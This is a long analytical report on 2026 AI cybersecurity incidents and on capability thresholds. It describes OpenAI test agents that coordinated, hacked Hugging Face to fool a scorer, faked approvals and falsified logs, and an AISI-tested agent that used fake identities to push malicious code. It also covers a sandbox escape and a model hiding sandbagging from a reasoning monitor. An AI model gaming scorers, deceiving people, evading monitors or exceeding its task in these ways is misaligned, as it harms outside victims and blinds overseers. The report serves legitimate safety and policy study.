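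## Attacks by AI agents during safety testing

In the earlier cases, spies and criminals set out to attack someone. In July 2026, however, AI agents attacked two real targets without being asked to. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing tried to get malicious code into a public software project. OpenAI and the institute were both measuring how well models can hack, and capability thresholds depend on this kind of testing.

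### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, had been assigned a different task, a test called ExploitGym. Each agent in the test gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

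According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The instructions allowed each agent to use only the specified flaw. Nobody asked the agents to contact each other, go online or access another company's systems, but they found ways to do all three.

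Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

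*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did next. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers, collected passwords and keys, and obtained some private data.

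The apparent aim was to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they concluded from the test's published description that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained improperly. They aimed to find other runs of the test on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

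OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so they gained nothing from the attack.

OpenAI gives a slightly different explanation, that the agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think that understanding the scorer mattered more than finding solutions, partly because many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. Keeping the answers off the internet would help prevent a repeat if the agents were looking for answers, but not if they were trying to find out how their work would be marked.

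### Approvals without a person

The agents organised the attack among themselves. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, mostly for research into fooling the scorer, and other agents later coordinated the work on Hugging Face. They developed conventions for telling each other to wait, go ahead or stop. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined in.

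Many of the agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. In a different exchange, an agent announced a plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

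This attack makes it harder to treat approval points as evidence of human control. Its records contain many requests for permission, pauses and replies, none of which came from a person. An investigator who could see only the timing of the commands might reasonably have concluded that a human manager was approving each stage.

Some of the agents also learned to falsify the developer's logs, which are usually the best evidence of who did what in an AI-run attack. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

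OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and they can't rule out deliberate deception. The number of agents on the message board is fairly reliable because it comes from the messages themselves, but the accounts of why particular agents acted as they did deserve more caution.

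### When OpenAI noticed

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack, but did not connect them.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team saw instances of both |
| 4 to 7 July | Caused an outage in an internal system | OpenAI investigated, rebuilt the system and restarted its tests |
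| 8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 13 July | Lost their access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | Were attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion |
| 19 July | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
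| 20 and 21 July | | OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents, told Hugging Face and made its role public |

OpenAI took about nine days to discover that its own agents had broken into another company, the last four of them after the victim had gone public. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the outage, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The people handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although weeks earlier another team had seen agents leaving messages.

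Better monitoring would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI already had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company later ran the current version on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about the break-in when it ran this check, and may have improved the system since July, but the agents discussed their plans so openly that the result is believable.

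How far the agents would have gone is less clear. A large share of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process shut them down but don't know which one. So the attack may have lost most of its force by accident, a day before Hugging Face closed it off and a week before OpenAI responded.

### The UK institute's test

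On 28 July, a week after OpenAI made its role public, the UK institute found that agents in one of its own tests had been acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. Staff had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. They had not told the agents to stay away from outside targets or to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

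In 10 of the runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that the institute had not authorized. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (about 21 percent of them), and one was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. There were none in the 44 runs with the other five models. Most of the 19 actions the institute catalogued came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

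That agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the people who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no resulting harm.

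The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, three days before the institute noticed it. Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked, so the activity went unnoticed until general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

As at OpenAI, an apparently impossible task contributed to some of the attacks. An error in the instructions led some agents to conclude that they couldn't succeed without going outside the intended scope. But other agents attacked even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so fixing the instructions would not have prevented all the attacks.

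OpenAI's agents ignored an explicit limit on how they could solve the task, whereas the UK institute hadn't explicitly limited its agents' use of outside targets. Even so, a human security tester would hardly need to be told that a practice exercise doesn't permit deceiving strangers.

### The replays

To test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook the people for part of the simulation, the institute recreated the situation with simulated people and ran the model again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often did reason that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results for models from other companies, though the problem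 was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

In some replays, the researchers told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. AISI (2026) found that this didn't lower the rate of attacks. If an honest mistake about the setting had caused the attacks, correcting it should have made them less frequent.

The targets in the replays were simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, however bad its stated reasons. It might have ignored the researchers' assurance because it recognised a test. The replays are therefore good evidence that the model's stated reasons did not control what it did, but weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it had every reason to consider real. The original incident provides some of that evidence, since the maintainer was real and the agent attacked anyway.

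The same ambiguity affects the results for newer Claude models, which attacked less often but were more likely to state that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, a model could do well in tests and still attack outside them.

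Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because if testers excuse every such case, a model can excuse any bad behaviour by calling its situation a simulation, and an agent on a real network could do the same.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had built all four. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. This makes their behaviour much easier to excuse than that of the models in the earlier tests. Anthropic didn't discover one of the incidents, from January 2026, until August.

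### Why the cases matter for thresholds

The human share of the attack on Hugging Face was close to zero by almost any measure. No person chose the victim, approved the break-in, selected the data or made any other decision in the attack. Even in the most automated criminal operations, a person usually named a target or described what kind to look for. A criminal's preparation could also count as human work on an attack, but the engineers who built OpenAI's test were not preparing one.

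Yet human decisions largely determined whether the attack could happen. OpenAI's staff lowered the safeguards, left the monitoring off and restarted the tests after the outage. A trigger based on the human share would classify the attack as extremely autonomous but would not account for any of those choices, which were the ones someone could have changed.

The attack's implications for operational independence are less clear. The agents picked their own victim and ran a complicated intrusion over several days without help, but they never achieved a result that anyone had asked for. Under OpenAI's whole-attack condition, the model works from a high-level goal, but here the goal was to solve a puzzle, and the agents carried out the attack without being told to. A model might be very good at attacks like this and still be unreliable when someone orders it to steal from a particular bank.

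The agents also used several previously unknown flaws, which is relevant to OpenAI's zero-day condition. But these were a few flaws in two or three companies' systems, which do not clearly count as "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI deferred its assessment under that condition to a later model, Astra.

Long-range Autonomy is the OpenAI definition that best fits the incident. This research category covers long sequences of actions without human direction, and by July 2026 the company had a detailed example of such a sequence from its own computers.

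The attack also shows a weakness in testing one agent at a time. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and one with little budget left passed its notes to another with much more. In effect, the agents improved their own scaffold during the test. A chain-length score for a single agent would have underestimated what the group could do.

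Google DeepMind's safety case and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse at the High level are required only before a model is released outside the company, so neither would have covered a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI does promise safeguards against a model's own misconduct if its staff will use the model on a large scale, but it is unclear whether a test with tens of thousands of agents counts as staff use.

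The autonomy condition in California's definition of a catastrophic cyberattack does cover an attack that nobody knew about, since such an attack has no meaningful human oversight. But the law also requires a high level of casualties or damage, and nothing in the published accounts suggests harm on that scale.

Developers need such tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, so they can't stop running them. They also have good reason to switch off some safeguards, since testing a model that refuses to hack shows little about how well it can hack. Testers should therefore contain and monitor a new model as if it had already reached the threshold. AISI has drawn much the same lesson and now plans real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened its systems, and now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in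 tests that involve tools.

### How much the tests reveal about criminal misuse

Both incidents are arguably poor evidence about criminals, because the testers had removed protections that a paying customer would have faced. When OpenAI later ran its model with the software and instructions that it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. AISI cautions that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and that it can't estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

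Few criminals could match the test's resources, either. OpenAI hasn't published the computing cost, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of credits just to analyse the records. Criminals also have no obvious use for an agent that abandons its instructions. An extortionist wants the agent to attack a chosen company, not to investigate how its work might be graded.

These objections apply strongly to any estimate of how often such attacks will happen, but much less to conclusions about ability. Removing the safeguards didn't give the models any skill they lacked, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face faced a real company's defences rather than a simulation without defenders. Criminals can also get around some of the practical limits. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates ran attacks through AI accounts that their victims paid for, and an attacker who runs an openly available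 model can leave out the filters. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

The UK incident is weaker evidence of a model's ability because its most serious attack failed when a maintainer rejected the code. It is more useful as evidence of what a model may do without being told to. This matters most to developers and ordinary users, who could end up responsible for an attack after giving an agent a difficult but legitimate task.

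### Lawsuits and investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and creating a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (AFP, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges the company knowingly developed and tested its technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

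Neither accusation depends on a capability threshold or on how much of the attack people carried out. The state's case is mainly about what OpenAI knew and what precautions it took, so it can cover harm that happened before release and fell far short of a catastrophe. The drawback is that a court will decide only after the damage what precautions were adequate, whereas developers are supposed to know in advance from a threshold.

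*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own account contains evidence he can use, especially the warning signs in May and the monitoring that the company had built but not switched on for these tests. OpenAI can answer that the agents relied on flaws nobody knew about and that the staff who restarted the tests did not know about the message board. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed.

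The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a 4 December Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. In Anthropic's case, the four incidents with the faulty configuration fit that description better than the UK test, where the institute had allowed internet access. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model once a company offers it to Europeans, but could not regulate earlier tests, even though the model might attack Europeans during them.

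## Restricting Astra and Mythos for their hacking ability

On 7 August 2026, less than three weeks after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that a different unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability. It declared the threshold met on 1 September and released Astra to the public two days later. Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April with Claude Mythos Preview and kept that model from the public, although its main safety policy has no cyber threshold and so didn't require this.

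### The tests behind the Critical label

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), internal tests and expert assessments convinced OpenAI on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. On 18 August it still called the evidence preliminary.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, has the most detailed evidence. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular ran the last two tests. The percentages for ExploitBench and ExploitGym come from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

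| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working attacks | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws, nearly all of them new, in software like OpenAI's own | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
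| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack tasks at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be partly due to memorization. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on these, and used two zero-days.

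Several of these tests start from a known flaw, whereas OpenAI's zero-day condition for Critical requires a model to find new ones. The tests that OpenAI's experts supervised are more relevant, because Astra had to find and exploit new flaws in widely used, hardened software. It had web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public one. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several new flaws in an operating system and use one to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

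Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with the Critical label. Astra found severe new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular may have defined "hardened" more strictly or given Astra less computing power. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but the stricter label is the safer choice when good tests disagree about a dangerous ability.

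There is much less evidence that Astra met the whole-attack condition. It succeeded 59% of the time on average in Irregular's long attack tasks, and in a separate set of exercises it scored 52% on the ones about evading detection. The system card doesn't describe any test in which Astra was given a general goal, devised a novel attack and ran it against a defended network. OpenAI needed only one of the two conditions to apply the label, and its summary of the finding is about discovering and exploiting flaws. The label therefore shows mainly that Astra is very good at exploit research, and much less about whether it could run an espionage campaign like the one in 2025 without human operators.

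### Did people guide Astra?

OpenAI restricted what people could do in the expert-led tests but did not measure their involvement. The experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but not share their knowledge, suggest ideas or influence the direction of the research. OpenAI contrasts this with most AI-assisted research, in which a person points the agent at a familiar part of the program and steers it away from dead ends.

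The expert-led tests prohibited even occasional guidance, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have loosened the test for Astra. The looser phrase it used in September, "without a person guiding each step", seems to have been a plain-language summary of the framework's "without human intervention".

A future framework that replaced the original with the summary would be more cautious, because weaker models would reach the threshold and OpenAI would have to apply its strictest safeguards sooner.

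Whether the browser test met the stricter wording depends on how one counts the experts' request after 29 hours. The experts did intervene between the first success and the final one, but they changed the goal and left the method to Astra. They could have set the same goal at the start if they had used the right version of the browser. OpenAI reports no such intervention in the operating system test.

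OpenAI describes the human interaction beyond the first prompt as "minimal", without saying how many messages people sent or how much time they spent. It also mentions "several" tests of this kind but reports the results of only two. So readers can't calculate the human share of the work or Astra's success rate.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, however, it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and encryption of the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" Astra's development until safeguards were in place.

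On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run and a significant amount of work on Astra were still on hold. On 28 August, four days before it declared the current version of Astra Critical, OpenAI restarted a large run, apparently for a future version.

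Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. But the Critical threshold may not have caused the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote in September that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident. It has not given the dates, but if the pause began on 20 July, when the company traced the intrusion to its own agents, it would have ended on 3 August, before anyone had concluded that Astra might be Critical. However, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

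The threshold clearly led to some of the restrictions. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including in ordinary internal use. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used by the work it covers.

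OpenAI gave several reasons for slowing down without stopping. It wanted time to bring its monitoring, security and alignment training up to the level its newer models required, and it gave safety research priority in moving to the more secure systems. It also needed smaller training runs to study the models' behaviour and check that the safeguards worked. That is a fair argument against a total halt, because a developer can't properly test safeguards on a model that nobody may run. OpenAI was also thinking about its competitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing "for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

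OpenAI probably did not break its commitment, at least on a literal reading. It announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so the requirement to halt never formally took effect. Under the framework, the company is also supposed to start work on safeguards before a formal decision if a model seems likely to reach a threshold, and OpenAI did so. But the sequence exposes a weakness in the commitment, because a company that decides both when a model is Critical and when its safeguards are adequate can make sure that it never has to halt.

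Some readers had expected more. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, described a critical capability as one at which a developer should "not train further". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, however, argued that the document wasn't much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would probably fill that gap by updating the framework before any of its models became Critical. It did not promise a rewrite until 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dates from 2023. OpenAI therefore had to decide what safeguards a Critical model needed while it was preparing to release one, a situation that a policy written in advance should prevent.

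### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI's framework doesn't prohibit releasing a Critical model if the company judges that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, calls Astra the most capable model the company had "broadly deployed".

The public version is supposed to withhold most of the abilities that led to Astra's label. When OpenAI asked for working exploits to prove that a flaw was real, the public version completed 2.4% of the tasks, compared with 92% for the version for Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

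OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Separate filters check what it doesn't refuse. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has added protections against them.

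Other safeguards are for harmful actions that no user requested. OpenAI recreated part of the Hugging Face incident by giving models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

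Monitoring, another of these safeguards, has become less dependable. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When OpenAI told each model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time and Sol nearly every time. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it hides abilities of its own accord. But a later model that did so could appear to fall short of Critical, and OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably detect this.

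### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking ability, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April. The model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers by itself, which would help attackers as well as defenders. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

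Anthropic instead offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The terms allow them to use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitors their use for abuse but decided not to block suspicious requests automatically, because defenders need to do much of the same work as attackers.

Many of the usual tests were too easy for Mythos Preview. It solved all 35 hacking puzzles that Anthropic used from the public set Cybench in each of ten attempts, so the score couldn't show how much more it could do. A test on the Firefox browser was more informative. The model received 50 groups of crashes and had to develop one into a working exploit, without the browser's outer layer of protection in place. Mythos Preview exploited four of the underlying flaws, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit only one,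 and not reliably.

Outside testers found that it was the first model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could carry out attacks from start to finish on at least small company networks with weak security. But it failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted software).

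An earlier version did escape from a different sandbox when a simulated user told it to get out and contact a researcher. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on some obscure public websites.

Mythos Preview would have been hard to classify under OpenAI's thresholds. The zero-days it found in browsers and operating systems resemble the evidence that OpenAI later used to classify Astra as Critical. Its attack on a simulated company's network is little help in judging whether it met the whole-attack condition, because the company had weak defences. Anthropic writes that the model found flaws "with minimal human steering" but, like OpenAI, doesn't measure how much steering there was.

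Anthropic did not base the decision on a formal threshold. It states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and its explanation doesn't mention a threshold in its separate compliance framework either. The online post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* interprets the footnote as a sign that the policy failed to control the release. A commenter replies that Anthropic may simply have seen a specific danger in the model, different from the general ones the policy covers.

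The commenter's explanation fits the rest of the system card better. Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risks in its policy remained low, and it thought the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The policy therefore didn't fail on the risks it was written for. But it wasn't the reason for the restriction, and if Anthropic's managers had been less worried about hacking, nothing in the policy would have required them to restrict the model because of its hacking ability.

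### A written threshold or case-by-case judgement

OpenAI, which has a cyber threshold, released Astra widely, while Anthropic, which doesn't have one, restricted Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that thresholds make companies less careful. Astra came out five months after Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had strengthened its filters by then. Anthropic also released its next model much as OpenAI released Astra. The public got Claude Fable 5, which blocks hacking tasks, and a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with those blocks lifted.

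The best argument for a written threshold is that outsiders can compare it with what the company does. Critics can object to OpenAI's partial pause because the company had published the words "halt further development". The threshold also seems to have encouraged early disclosure. OpenAI announced its suspicions about Astra within a day, more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion, whereas Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and published its assessment six weeks later.

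Setting a threshold in advance should also make it harder for a company to adjust its standards to suit a product it wants to sell. OpenAI's wording gives only weak protection against this, because so much depends on what the company counts as "hardened", "many" or adequate. Its staff had to use a great deal of judgement to apply the threshold.

A company that relies on judgement can respond to a danger its policy leaves out. Anthropic had removed the last references to cyber operations from its policy only two months before it restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic could also choose a response that suited the problem. Giving the model to the maintainers of important software let them fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, which a halt in development would not have done.

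However, Anthropic could have reversed the decision the next day without breaking a promise. It also did not say in advance what evidence would lead it to restrict another model or stop training one. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic held that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may have been true, but Anthropic had published no cyber threshold that outsiders could check this claim against.

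## The human share of the work as a trigger

A trigger based on the human share would require a developer to apply safeguards once people do less than a set fraction of an attack's work. Anthropic estimated that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the effort in the 2025 espionage campaign, so 10 percent is an obvious limit to try. Anthropic also published working times for two stages of that campaign, which are enough to test this limit.

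### One campaign, several percentages

In the exploitation example, the human share of the time is lowest if the operator's shortest review (two minutes) went with Claude's longest run (four hours), which gives 2/(2 + 240), or about 0.8 percent. It is highest if the longest review (ten minutes) went with the shortest run (one hour), which gives 10/(10 + 60), or about 14 percent. In the data example, the same method gives a range from 5/(5 + 360), or about 1.4 percent, to 20/(20 + 120), or about 14 percent.

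Anthropic doesn't say which review times go with which run times. Longer runs probably gave the operator more to read. If the longest reviews went with the longest runs and the shortest with the shortest, the human share was roughly 3 to 5 percent in both examples. That would easily trip a 10 percent trigger, but other ways of counting the same work would not.

| What is counted | Exploitation | Data theft | Under 10%? |
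|---|---|---|---|
| Working time, lowest estimate | 0.8% | 1.4% | Yes |
| Working time, highest estimate | 14% | 14% | No |
| Steps in Anthropic's published lists | 12.5% (2 of 16) | 18% (2 of 11) | No |
| Authorisations at the published approval points | 100% | 100% | No |

The count of steps is the most arbitrary, because Anthropic could have described the same work in five steps or fifty. People supply all authorisations by definition, so the human share of those is always 100%. A useful count of decisions would also have to cover the ones Claude made without asking, perhaps including the decision to create a hidden account in a victim's system.

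Nobody seems to have published such a count for an attack, but Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports one for ordinary use of Claude Code. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attribute each to Claude or the user. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20 percent of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each message from a person led to about ten actions by Claude, so if messages and actions count equally, the human share is about 9 percent, the only one of the three figures that would meet the trigger.

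The choice of what to count also affects the human share in the case of one attacker who breached nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* cites the research firm Gambit Security's findings that 1,088 prompts from the attacker led to 5,317 commands, and that Claude Code ran about 75 percent of the remote commands sent to government computers. If prompts and commands count equally, the human share is 17 percent. If only remote commands count, it is at most about 25 percent, since other software may have run some of the rest. Some of the prompts may not have directed the attack, since the attacker began by posing as part of a bug bounty programme, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*.

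Preparation can affect the human share more than any of this. Suppose a group spends 400 hours building a scaffold, and its agents then work for ten hours on each victim. Preparation alone makes the human share about 57 percent if there are 30 victims and about 12 percent if there are 300, although the model does the same work in each attack.

### How many attacks one person can run

The best argument for the measure is that it reflects how much labour an attacker saves, and therefore how many attacks one person can run. Robotics researchers worked out the relationship more than twenty years ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define "robot attention demand" as the fraction of the time that a person has to spend on a robot:

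attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Neglect time is how long the robot can work acceptably while the person ignores it. If Claude's working time stands in for neglect time, this fraction equals the human share. Dividing 1 by the fraction gives the "fan-out", an estimate of how many robots one person can run at once. *FleetScape* (2026) used a version of this formula to choose the number of drones for a study of pilots.

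Suppose one criminal supervises several intrusions, and each needs ten minutes of review after every four hours of work by an agent. The human share is 10 of every 250 minutes, or 4 percent. While one agent works, the criminal can review 24 others, so he can run 25 intrusions at once. Cutting each review to five minutes lowers the share to about 2 percent and raises the number of intrusions to 49. By contrast, lowering the share from 50 to 40 percent raises the number only from 2 to 2.5. Small differences in the share therefore matter most when it is already low, which is also when estimates of it are least reliable. Based on the times Anthropic published for the exploitation example, one operator could have supervised from 7 to 121 intrusions.

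These are upper limits, and real operators usually manage fewer. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into working out which robot needs attention, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. They expected the first two to take longer as the number of robots grew. They also point out that a person who doesn't trust a robot may watch it work, and then isn't free to do anything else. If the 2025 operators watched Claude this way, Anthropic's figures for human time may be too low.

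Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to a simulation of drones. The predicted number of drones one operator could control fell by up to 67 percent, mainly because of delays when operators lost track of what was happening. It fell by 36 percent even in a highly automated system where people stepped in only for exceptions. The same reductions would cut the criminal's 25 intrusions to about 8 and 16, respectively. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots.

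Delays probably do less harm to a hacker than to a drone operator, though. A drone that waits too long for instructions may crash, while a hacking agent that waits for approval usually just loses time, with some added risk that the victim will notice it. An attacker can also abandon a failed intrusion and start another. The Next Web reports that single operators in Anthropic's 2026 cases handled dozens of victims in parallel, so numbers like 25 are realistic for at least some attackers.

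### What else changes the human share

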